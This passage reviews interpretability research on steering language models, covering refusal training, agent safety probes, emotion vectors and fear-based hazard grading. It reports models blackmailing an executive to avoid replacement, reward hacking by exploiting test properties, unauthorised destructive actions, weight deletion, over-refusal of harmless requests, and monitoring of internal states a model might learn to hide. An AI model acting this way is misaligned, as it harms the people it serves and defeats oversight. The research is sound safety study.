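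| Model and method | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8 |
| Llama, ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7 |
| Llama, RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 55.1 |
| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4 |
| Qwen, ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0 |
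| Qwen, RepBend | 1.9% | 100% | 46.2 |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7 |

RepBend stopped more attacks, but it also made Llama refuse most of the harmless requests and Qwen refuse all of them. HARC made both models much safer without making them refuse so many harmless requests. On a second set of harmless requests, HARC lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 9.4% to 4.2% but raised Llama's slightly, from 7.4% to 8.1%. HARC also worked on Llama-3.1-70B, where three of the four kinds of attack succeeded less than 1% of the time and the success rate of the fourth fell from 68.8% to 24.2%.

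It is less certain that the link between harm and refusal produced these gains. The formula rewards a model for having both signals but doesn't require one to cause the other. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more alike in the layers the researchers targeted, which fits their explanation. But HARC also has the term that protects answers to harmless requests, which ordinary refusal training lacked, and this may explain much of the difference in unnecessary refusals.

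HARC also relies on the model's existing ability to recognise harm, and it helped least with requests the model treated as harmless throughout. The researchers tested HARC only in chat. Since a refusal and a tool choice can have different internal causes, an agent trained with HARC might refuse harmful requests more often and still choose a forbidden tool during a task it had accepted. The corresponding remedy for agents would be to directly train the link between judgement and tool choice.

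### Steering an agent at the command line

Steering can reduce harmful actions by agents, although it is often unclear whether it does so by changing their judgement. In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Before each command, a probe checks the model's activations for signs that the next step will be harmful. The probe was right in 95–99% of test steps, depending on the model. If it detects a risk, the system steers the model and generates a new command.

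The steering vector uses the ten activation dimensions that matter most to the probe, and adds the same amount to each. Another language model tries about eight strengths, rates each resulting command for safety and usefulness, and keeps the best one. The table shows how often the next step was harmful and how often the model's text broke down, meaning it repeated itself in a loop or stopped mid-sentence.

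| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Llama: breakdown | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmful | Qwen: breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 2.4% | 91.3% | 4.3% |
| Written reminder | 47.6% | 2.4% | 82.6% | 8.7% |
| Ten dimensions chosen by the probe | 16.7% | 28.3% | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| Ten random dimensions | 26.2% | 14.3% | 26.1% | 4.3% |
| Random direction | 40.0% | 5.0% | 30.4% | 13.0% |

Across these two models and Gemma-2-9B, steering reduced harmful steps from 86.0% to 13.4% but raised breakdowns from 2.2% to 18.5%. Even if every extra breakdown had replaced a harmful command, breakdowns would explain less than half of the improvement on Llama and about a tenth on Qwen. The samples were small, though, and the 4.3% on Qwen is one case in 23.

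As a control, changing ten random dimensions achieved about four fifths of the improvement on Llama and three quarters on Qwen. Much of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model and letting another model pick the safest result. The probe's dimensions improved the result further, but it is hard to interpret this gain as a higher estimate of harm. Luo and colleagues chose dimensions by the size of their weights in the probe and ignored whether each weight indicated harm or safety, so the vector can push some dimensions towards harm and others towards safety. The researchers chose the vector's overall sign by checking which sign made the model behave more safely on training examples.

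Some breakdowns seem avoidable. On Llama, steering only the last token instead of all of them cut breakdowns from 28.3% to 2.4% but raised harmful steps from 16.7% to 26.2%. On Qwen, using five dimensions instead of ten eliminated the breakdowns and left harmful steps at 4.3%, but the same change on Llama raised harmful steps to 64.3%. The best steering strength averaged 1.6 on Llama, 7.9 on Qwen and 59.0 on Gemma, so engineers have to tune the method for each model.

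The full system had a modest effect on harmless tasks. When Luo and colleagues reran tasks that the agents had completed without protection, the protected agents completed 91% to 96% of them.

In another test, the harmful instruction came from material that the agent read during a harmless task. The probe did not reliably detect the danger, but when Luo and colleagues switched the steering on manually, the share of successful attacks on Qwen fell from 86.7% to 6.7% without any breakdowns. Steering thus changed the action despite the probe's failure, whereas Chen and colleagues could read safety information that had little influence on the action. Luo and colleagues reported no random control for this test, so a general disturbance may again explain part of the effect.

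## Steering fear, desperation and calm in language models

As the tool experiments showed, a model can judge an action to be harmful and still prefer it. Fear might influence actions more than such a judgment does, because in people it combines an estimate of danger with a readiness to respond. Language models have learned from human writing how frightened, calm and desperate people behave, and researchers can change what models do by steering along the corresponding directions. But a stronger signal of threat can make a model more careful in one situation and more ruthless in another.

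### How Anthropic built the emotion vectors

The main study comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 words for emotions and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each story. They started at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion they calculated

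vector = average for stories about this emotion − average over all emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as their length and style. As a result, the "afraid" vector represents how fear differs from the average emotion, not from a neutral state.

The vectors still picked up some features unrelated to emotion. To remove them, the researchers recorded the model's activations on emotionally neutral conversations and found the main directions of variation, keeping enough of them to account for half of the variance. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along these directions. For example, if a vector is (3, 4) and neutral text varies mainly along the first axis, the cleaned vector is (0, 4). The main findings also held with the uncleaned vectors.

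The emotion vectors form a pattern similar to the one psychologists find in people. They differ most along a direction that runs from fear and panic to joy. An emotion's position on it correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models, so the pattern isn't specific to Claude.

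Steering strengths are harder to transfer, as the experiments with command-line agents also showed. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), all nine models responded in the expected direction, but similar strengths raised the measured emotion by 16 in one model and by 7,591 in another.

### Fear vectors and actual danger

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether vectors built from stories respond only to frightening words. They varied the dose in a message from a user who has taken Tylenol, which is poisonous in large doses, for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. These changes must come from what the number means, because the rest of the message stayed the same.

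In a second version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, although the user sounds equally cheerful in both messages, so it followed the danger rather than the user's tone. The early layers showed no clear difference between the doses, but one grew in the later layers, where the network had combined the number with its context.

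This makes the fear vectors a plausible part of the model's hazard estimate. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is currently reading or writing, including a fictional character's emotion, rather than a lasting mood.

There is also some evidence that adding fear raises the estimate of danger. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that, in models that process both images and text, steering with fear and anger vectors shifted judgements of a picture towards "dangerous", and steering with a happiness vector shifted them towards "safe". Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on which emotions the models saw in the pictures.

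The result for anger is a little surprising, because *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) cites research in which fear made people's judgements more pessimistic but anger made them more optimistic. The image models may have responded to unpleasantness in general, or they may have learned that scenes with an angry person are often dangerous. A shift towards "dangerous" also doesn't show that a model has become better at finding hazards, a question that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) takes up for building inspection.

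### Making one option less attractive

Emotion vectors also influence which tasks a model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between the activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs from a set of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

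Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low. To test whether the vectors influenced the choices, the researchers steered the model only while it read half of the activities, adding a vector half as long as a typical activation. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with a rival would then win about 77% of their comparisons with "blissful" steering and about 15% with "hostile" steering.

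As with a conservative safety critic, the change applied to only some options, so the model could still rank them. But the scores don't show why an option became less appealing. The model might have rated it as more dangerous, more unpleasant or more likely to involve a hostile person.

### Blackmail and cheating under pressure

Anthropic then steered the model in a version of its blackmail test, where the model learns that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, though the released model rarely does.

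The "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's desperate emails. It became active again as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. Steering towards desperation made blackmail more common, and steering towards calm made it less common. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% with more desperation and less calm, and fell to 0% with the reverse. Steering away from calm also produced some extreme replies, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

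Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate anger made blackmail more common, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed the model's hesitation. Although nervousness and desperation are both unpleasant responses to a threat, nervousness seems to make the model less likely to blackmail and desperation more likely. Anthropic's summary gives no blackmail result for the "afraid" vector, which could have either effect.

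Williams notes that steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. This result also makes a fall in blackmail weaker evidence for the effect of a particular emotion than a rise, because blackmail takes several steps of planning and many kinds of interference could disrupt it.

The second test concerned reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing the real task. Claude had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its correct solution was too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and used a shortcut that works only for such lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating, and subsided when the tests passed. Across a set of similar tasks, adding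 the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

### When the tone doesn't match the internal state

Steering the model away from calm increased cheating about as much as steering it towards desperation. The model steered away from calm wrote outbursts in capital letters and openly asked whether it was supposed to cheat. Under steering towards desperation, its reasoning was sometimes methodical, with no visible sign of emotion.

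A person or program that reads only the text could therefore miss the state that led to the cheating. Anthropic suggests monitoring the emotion vectors and looking more closely at the model's output when desperation or panic spikes. Such a monitor would have to deal with false alarms, since the same vectors respond to other people's emotions. In the blackmail test, it might have gone off when the model read the executive's emails.

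Anthropic also warns against training models not to express emotion, because the internal representations might remain and the model could learn to hide them. A developer who rewards a reassuring tone could lose a warning sign without making the model safer.

### Replications on open models

Two experiments repeated the blackmail test on Google's open Gemma models, with very different results. *Gemotions* followed Anthropic's method on Gemma 4 31B, using 171,000 stories and 100 trials per condition. The model chose blackmail in 86% of trials without steering, 82% with added calm, 89% with added desperation and 91% with calm subtracted. Each change was in the expected direction, but even the gap between 82% and 91% could be due to chance. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase.

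The effect was much larger in a smaller experiment on Gemma 3 12B, with 15 to 20 runs per condition. The experimenter built a single direction from 20 pairs of sentences, each pair describing the same situation in a desperate and a calm way. Unlike *Gemotions*, this experiment measured how often the output remained coherent and compared steering with this direction to steering with random vectors.

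| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent output |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, single strength | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, single strength | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Four random vectors, double strength | 0% | 0% |

The drop in blackmail from 67% to 13% is the clearest result, because the model still wrote coherently in every run. The rise to 80% is only two or three more runs, but it may understate the effect because an incoherent run can't contain a working blackmail threat. If all the blackmail came from coherent runs, then every coherent run contained blackmail.

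At double strength, random vectors stopped all blackmail, but only because the model produced nonsense, which shows why it matters to measure coherence. Calm steering at the same strength left most of the output coherent, which is evidence that the direction itself matters. However, the experiment didn't test random vectors at single strength, so the cleanest result has no matched control.

By the end of the model's reasoning in the same experiment, a probe for the decision itself could distinguish runs about to end in blackmail from those that weren't, with an accuracy of about 0.74, where guessing gives 0.5. Steering along this decision direction barely changed the blackmail rate, which stayed between 53% and 60%. Removing the direction from all 48 layers stopped the blackmail but turned every output into gibberish.

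This resembles the finding that a model's judgement of a tool call can be easy to read but have little influence on its action. The explanation is less clear here because the decision and desperation directions were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The emotional part may have made the difference, but the experimenter also steered the two directions at different layers and scales, which could explain the difference equally well.

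### Relaxed agents and destructive actions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that calm doesn't make agents safer in general, even if it reduces blackmail. The researchers collected real programming sessions in which an early version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before the destructive step, then steered the model's activations as it continued.

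Steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made the model more likely to take destructive actions and less likely to stop and think first. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects, as did those for being perfectionist, cautious or analytical. Without steering, pleasant emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar sessions.

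Anthropic suggests that pleasant emotions push the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones make it stop and consider the risks. If so, steering may change how long the model deliberates rather than directly changing its estimate of danger. When it deliberates longer, the model may notice a danger it would otherwise have overlooked.

The two Claude experiments used different models and slightly different vectors, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Differences between the tasks could also explain the results. In the blackmail test, a long chain of reasoning leads the model towards blackmail, and agitation gives it a reason to go through with it. In the programming sessions, the harm comes from thinking too little.

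The researchers also steered a feature that represents unsafe code. In one session, the model was searching another program's memory for login credentials. Strongly amplifying the feature often made the model recognise the task as unsafe and refuse to continue. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model didn't consider the search and used ordinary methods instead. In some other sessions, moderate amplification made the harmful action more common, and only strong amplification led to refusal. Moderate amplification may only make the model think of the dangerous action, while strong amplification also activates the action's bad associations.

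### Moderate and extreme emotions in agents

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, studied the effect of strength more systematically with a method called E-STEER. They described each emotion with three numbers from −10 to 10: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (helpless to in control). They found the corresponding features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

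They tested the method on single questions and on an agent with separate parts for planning, deciding and carrying out steps. On all three scales, the agent's overall success was highest at moderate settings and fell towards the extremes. The table shows the settings that did best on the agent's tasks and those that reduced harmful, biased or false output when a language model was under attack. The percentages are relative to a neutral setting.

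| Scale | Best setting for agent success | Setting that reduced unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | −3 (success up 16.0%) | −3 (risk down 52.7%) |
| Arousal | +3 (up 16.7%) | −3 (down 21.7%) |
| Dominance | +3 (up 28.0%) | +6 (down 68.3% on average) |

Mildly unpleasant emotion helped in both cases. It also made the agent reject its own plans more often, and its plans were valid 33.2% more often than in the neutral state. This fits the Mythos result that unpleasant emotions lead to more deliberation. The benefit may not extend to strong emotion, because the agent's success rate varied widely along the valence scale, and the gap between the best and worst settings was larger than the average success rate.

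Psychologists usually describe fear as unpleasant, excited and helpless. The safest settings in E-STEER were unpleasant, calm and in control, so they share only unpleasantness with fear and are closer to sober concern. These results are uncertain. At high dominance, the model often gave a generic refusal, which lowers the risk without showing better judgement. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, steering toward highly excited or confident states could still bypass the safeguards.

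Sun and colleagues also replaced the emotion features with randomly chosen ones. This reduced the variation in performance on logic questions by 70.9%, so the choice of features mattered there. They didn't report the same control for the agent or the safety tests.

### Danger to others and danger to the agent

For the agent that deletes database tables, the only danger comes from its own action, so a higher estimate of danger makes it more careful. In the blackmail test, the model also faces danger from doing nothing.

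Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that it will be shut down if it does nothing and a 40% chance that blackmail will harm the executive. It assigns a loss of 2 to either outcome and assumes that blackmail would prevent the shutdown. The expected loss is 0.6 for doing nothing and 0.8 for blackmail, so the model does nothing. If an engineer raises only the shutdown estimate to 60%, the expected loss from doing nothing rises to 1.2 and the model chooses blackmail. Raising the estimated chance of harm to the executive makes blackmail less attractive. If the engineer doubles both original estimates, the expected losses are 1.2 for doing nothing and 1.6 for blackmail, so the model still does nothing.

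More alarm doesn't necessarily make an agent more cautious. The effect depends on whether the danger would come from the agent's action or would threaten the agent if it failed to act. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), an example of the second case, adding a self-preservation vector tended to increase risky choices in three models, and subtracting it tended to reduce them.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found in *The Pain Axis* that models partly distinguish danger to themselves from danger to other people. They used short sentences to build directions for pain, fear and other negative states, then compared the directions' activity in conversations. The pain direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. The fear direction responded to a user's suffering but not to harm aimed at the model, which fits the fear response to the Tylenol overdose. A fear vector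 may therefore represent danger to other people better than its name suggests.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 models a choice of buttons, some of which would delete the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. Without steering, the models pressed a harmful button in 0–5% of trials. After steering or fine-tuning towards pain, they did so in 51–94%. Steering with fear vectors or random vectors of the same length led to far fewer harmful choices than steering towards pain.

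The models also deleted their own weights and pressed harmful buttons that offered nothing in return, so they weren't simply protecting themselves. The 32-billion-parameter model answered factual questions as accurately as before, which makes a general breakdown unlikely, at least in that model. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pain direction mainly disrupts the model's usual avoidance of harm. An engineer who tried to make a model more careful by giving it a signal of harm to itself could therefore make it less careful.

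Steering might also work without changing any estimate of danger. Anthropic built its vectors from stories, so a model steered towards desperation may write what a desperate character would do. In fiction, nervous people often hesitate and desperate people often break rules, which matches the blackmail results. Researchers could ask the steered model how likely a shutdown is, which would help to distinguish this explanation from a changed belief.

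### Whether inducing fear could matter morally

If a model could suffer, deliberately making it afraid would need a justification. Sofroniew and colleagues call the states they found functional emotions, meaning patterns of behaviour like those of a person feeling an emotion. They stress that these states don't imply subjective experience. In its system card, Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally.

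The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They argue that Claude's emotion vectors only influence its output, as any other part of the context does. The Mythos experiments weaken this objection a little, because steering changed how often the model stopped to think. That is still far from the coordinated, lasting change Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

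Williams approaches the question through valence, the quality that makes a state pleasant or unpleasant. On a widely held view, a being matters morally if it has conscious experiences of this kind. A model would then need states that play the role of pleasure or displeasure, and those states would have to be conscious. Williams argues that the current evidence doesn't establish that models have such states, conscious or not. Claude uses the same vectors for its own supposed emotions and for those of users and fictional characters, so the vectors could be beliefs about emotions or part of playing a role.

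Williams found that none of the three main studies, including Anthropic's, tested whether a model acts to change its own state, as a person with a headache takes a painkiller. Williams regards the question as open. Tagliabue and colleagues point out that people usually treat pain as enough reason to protect a human or an animal. They leave open whether a pain-like state in a model would also have to be conscious to justify protecting the model.

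In the Mythos experiments, steering with the vectors for being cautious and analytical reduced destructive actions, as did steering with those for frustration and paranoia. Developers who want an agent to think before it acts could try the cautious and analytical vectors first, which may avoid inducing a state that resembles distress.

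## Whether an injected fear signal sharpens hazard detection or lowers the threshold

A model steered towards fear may report more hazards because it recognises them better, or because it reports them on less evidence. Xiaoshan Zhou of the University of Sydney tried to distinguish these explanations in *FearCaut-Qwen*, using a model that grades buildings damaged by earthquakes.

### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

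Signal detection theory assumes that an observer reduces each building to a single number, the strength of the evidence for danger, and calls the building unsafe if the number exceeds a threshold. The numbers for safe buildings and for unsafe ones form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the point halfway between the centres. An observer with a high c needs strong evidence before reporting a hazard.

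Both values follow from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of unsafe buildings that the observer calls unsafe, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of other buildings that the observer calls unsafe:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An inspector who catches 84% of unsafe buildings and wrongly flags 16% of the others has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a c of 0. If d′ rises to 3 and c stays at 0, the inspector catches 93% of unsafe buildings and wrongly flags 7% of the others. If d′ stays at 2 and c falls to −1, the inspector catches 98% and wrongly flags 50%.

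For a rate of 0 or 1, z is infinite. Zhou therefore uses a standard correction, citing *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999):

H = (hits + 0.5) / (unsafe buildings + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (other buildings + 1)

### From emotional photographs to damaged buildings

The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, takes images and text as input. It first writes a description of a building's damage from photographs. It then uses this description, similar past cases and inspection rules to grade the building green (usable), yellow (restricted) or red (unsafe).

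Zhou built the fear direction from photographs of emotional scenes, whereas Anthropic built Claude's emotion vectors from stories. Frightening photographs often show disasters, so a direction built from them might represent rubble rather than fear. To prevent this, Zhou filtered out pictures related to earthquakes, damaged buildings, war and similar subjects, which removed 45% of the fear pictures. The direction is the average activation for 211 of the remaining fear pictures minus the average for 211 neutral ones. Zhou used separate emotional photographs to choose a strength of half this difference, and fixed it before testing the buildings.

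The test set had 65 buildings, of which 37 were unsafe. The study reports rates, but the counts in the table follow from them.

| Steering | Unsafe buildings caught (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction of equal size | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

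Adding fear raised the hit rate from 27.0% to 75.7%. The steered model called 38 buildings unsafe, with 28 hits and 10 false alarms. The corrected formulas give a hit rate H of 28.5/38 and a false-alarm rate F of 10.5/29, which reproduce the reported sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). The criterion fell by 1.515 and sensitivity by 0.493, so Zhou concludes that fear mainly lowered the threshold and did not improve discrimination.

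The effect depended on the steering direction. With a happiness direction at the same strength, the model caught only one more unsafe building than it did without steering. At twice the strength, the fear direction raised the hit rate by 62 percentage points, while none of five random directions raised it by more than 11. But Zhou could not test whether another unpleasant emotion would work as well, because every sadness direction made the model label almost all the emotional photographs as sad. In the earlier experiment on image models, anger also shifted judgements towards "dangerous".

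### How firm the fall in sensitivity is

The fall in the criterion is much more certain than the fall in sensitivity, which depends heavily on the baseline having no false alarms. With one false alarm, the same correction would have given a baseline d′ of 1.03, the same as after fear steering, but the criterion would still have fallen by about 1.27.

The random direction has the same problem. It added two correct warnings and two false ones, which was enough to lower d′ by 0.60, more than the fear direction did. Zhou takes this as a sign that a random push can damage the model's internal representation, but four buildings are weak evidence for that. The d′ of −0.11 after subtracting fear is even less informative. The model never called a building unsafe, so its answers don't show how well it can tell safe buildings from unsafe ones, and the negative value comes entirely from the correction.

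Accuracy would be a misleading alternative, because calling every building unsafe would have been right 57% of the time (37 of the 65 were unsafe). Without steering, the model gave 40% of the buildings the right grade.

### When the trade is worth making

With fear steering, the agent caught 18 more unsafe buildings but also raised 10 more false alarms. On this test set, that trade is worthwhile if missing an unsafe building is more than 10/18, or 0.56, times as bad as a false alarm. Almost any inspector would accept it, since a miss can kill people and a false alarm keeps them out of a usable building.

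The answer changes where unsafe buildings are rarer. If p is the share of buildings that are unsafe, a miss must cost more than

(0.357 / 0.486) × (1 − p) / p

times as much as a false alarm. The two numbers in the first fraction are the increases in the false-alarm rate and the hit rate. If 10% of buildings are unsafe, a miss must be at least 6.6 times as costly, and if 1% are unsafe, about 73 times. This assumes that the two rates stay the same in the new setting. Zhou also points out that the same shift would cause excessive warnings in a system whose criterion was already well placed.

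Better descriptions of the damage would avoid much of this trade-off. When Zhou gave the unsteered model the dataset's own descriptions, it caught 23 unsafe buildings, including 13 of the 27 it had missed, and the reported d′ and c imply that it closed no usable ones. Zhou argues that better perception would still not have fixed the model's reluctance to call buildings unsafe, because c remained at 0.91. The published system that Zhou reconstructed had additional training for this step and graded 66% of buildings correctly, so the reconstruction may have needed fear steering more than the original would.

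### Moving an ordinary threshold instead

The model assigns a probability to each grade, so an engineer could lower the probability needed to call a building unsafe instead of steering the model. Zhou tried this, lowering the threshold until the unsteered model called 38 buildings unsafe, the same number as the steered model. At that threshold, the unsteered model had a d′ of 0.53, compared with 1.03 for the steered model. On a score that averages performance over the three grades, it reached 0.376, compared with 0.556 for the steered model. No threshold raised the unsteered model's score above 0.453.

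Zhou considers this the practical argument for steering. The reported values imply that steering with fear caught 28 unsafe buildings and gave 10 false alarms, while lowering the threshold caught 25 and gave 13. A difference of three buildings on each measure is too small to show that steering is generally better.

This comparison also complicates the claim that fear reduced sensitivity. Lowering a threshold on fixed probabilities cannot change the evidence, so in theory d′ should have stayed constant, but it fell by about 0.99, twice as much as it did with fear. Either the evidence doesn't form two equally wide bell curves or the sample is too small, and in both cases comparing d′ at very different criteria is risky. Fear seems to have blurred the distinction between safe and unsafe buildings compared with the original model, but sharpened it slightly compared with an ordinary threshold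 that produces the same number of warnings.

A prompt can move the criterion too. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that telling language models how common a category was mainly changed their criterion and left their sensitivity roughly the same. But the size of the effect was hard to control. In a chat-trained version of Gemma 3 4B, changing the wording cut the shift in log-odds from 10.65 to 5.61.

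### A lower threshold or stronger evidence

Raising the model's estimate of danger by the same amount in every case has the same effect as lowering its threshold, as with the insulin controller's filter. A fall in c could therefore come from either change, and d′ and c can't be used to tell which.

Zhou's two-step design allowed fear steering in one step at a time. Steering only while the model described the photographs produced 94.4% of the full increase in the hit rate. Steering only while it chose the grade, with the description and all other text unchanged, produced 5.6%, or one extra building. Steering therefore worked mostly by changing what the model wrote about the building, and hardly changed how it turned a description into a grade, at least at this strength.

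Adding fear made the damage in those descriptions more severe on average, raising the total severity score from 5.02 to 6.57. But subtracting fear also raised the score, from 5.31 to 6.60 among the buildings compared, even though the model then rated no building unsafe. For individual buildings, the change in severity correlated only weakly with the change in grade (0.31). Agreement on the type of construction also fell to 27 of the 65 buildings, so steering disturbed details unrelated to danger. *FearCaut-Qwen* therefore doesn't show a clean increase in the hazard estimate, even though the change happened before the final decision.

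The neurons that the model relies on to recognise fear did not produce the effect either. Zhou found 256 neurons that responded strongly to frightening photographs. Switching them off lowered the model's recognition of fear by 12.9 percentage points and barely affected its recognition of other emotions. But when they were amplified or switched off, the number of unsafe buildings the model caught changed by only one. Their overlap with the neurons linked to unsafe verdicts was also no greater than chance would predict.

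The study covers one model and one small set of buildings, and some test buildings come from the same earthquakes as the past cases the model could consult. Zhou recommends repeating it with other models and other kinds of disaster.

### The same pattern without fear

Other experiments suggest that steering often shifts the criterion, even when no emotion is involved. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether an action was warranted, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. The correct answer depends on the state of the room, so a model that always says yes gets half the answers wrong.

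Most of the models with a reliably measured criterion were too reluctant to act. The researchers steered four models towards acting, then trained each to imitate its steered copy. This moved the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity, and a random direction of the same size did not have this effect. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant and fell for those too ready to act. Zhou's building model was extremely reluctant, so a push towards reporting danger could help it a lot.

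### Fear and risk judgement in people

Zhou based the method on evidence that fear makes people more cautious. The broadest support comes from *The influence of fear on risk taking*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, which combined 136 effects from 9,544 participants. Fear was associated with less risk taking and higher estimates of risk, with an average correlation of 0.22. The correlation was similar for estimates of how likely a bad outcome was (0.17) and judgements of its value (0.18), so fear may affect both. Results varied widely between studies. The average was 0.15 in experiments that induced fear and 0.33 in comparisons involving people with anxiety disorders, so part of the overall relationship may reflect lasting differences between people.

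*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 7,000 participants, that used film clips to induce emotions, including fear and anxiety. The clips strongly affected the intended emotions, but people who watched them took about as much financial risk as people who saw no clip. The experiment measured choices with money at stake, so it doesn't rule out an effect on how dangerous people think something is.

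Results from studies that measure sensitivity and the criterion separately also differ from the pattern in Zhou's model. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, de Voogd, Hagenberg and colleagues (2022) had 52 people look for a faint striped pattern under occasional threat of electric shock. The threat raised sensitivity (d′) from 1.55 to 1.66, and the researchers found no evidence that it moved the criterion. In *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, threat of shock changed neither measure when people judged whether behaviour was aggressive.

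*Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (Globig, Witte and colleagues, 2021) provides a closer parallel. Participants watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and guessed which kind of factory they were in, knowing that one kind would lose them points. Some did this while expecting to give a speech in front of judges. This threatened group needed weaker evidence to conclude that they were in the bad factory. According to a model of their decisions, this was because they took in bad news faster, not because they started out more pessimistic. The threat also removed a bias towards good news. Participants without the threat correctly identified 80% of good factories and 72% of bad ones, while the threatened group identified 76% and 77%.

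"Caution" can also mean being slow to report danger. Ngai and Jin (2025), in *The Impact of Top-Down Attention on Emotion Ensemble Perception*, asked people whether a group of faces looked fearful overall. When participants looked specifically for fear, they required more evidence before deciding and answered "fearful" less often. An inspector who is cautious in this sense might miss more hazards.

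*The Impact of Emotional States on Construction Workers' Recognition Ability* (Chong, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes the human task most like Zhou's. Construction workers judged whether photographs of building sites showed a hazard, and were correct 75.4% of the time after viewing disturbing pictures, compared with 92.3% after neutral ones. The disturbing pictures were meant to evoke negative emotion in general, not fear alone. Because 13 of every 16 site photographs contained a hazard, a worker who reported a hazard every time would have scored 81%. A lower threshold is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, and the workers probably became worse at recognising hazards.

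## Beliefs about danger that the evidence contradicts

Zhou's steered model graded each building once and got no feedback on its warnings. An agent that works in one place for months does get feedback, so if someone has inflated its estimate of danger, its experience will contradict that estimate.

### How experience wears down an inflated estimate

Take the software agent that retires database tables in a company where one deletion in ten would destroy live data. Suppose a developer makes the agent 90% sure that it works in a risky company, where the figure is 36%, and leaves 10% for the true figure. Bayes' rule specifies how evidence should change this confidence:

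new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence in a risky company / probability of the evidence in an ordinary one)

The agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the company is risky. A check has a 0.64 probability of finding no live job in a risky company and 0.9 in an ordinary one, so that result multiplies the odds by 0.71. Finding a live job multiplies them by 3.6. The table assumes that one check in ten finds a live job.

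| Checks so far | Confidence that the company is risky | Estimated danger per deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 20% | 15% |
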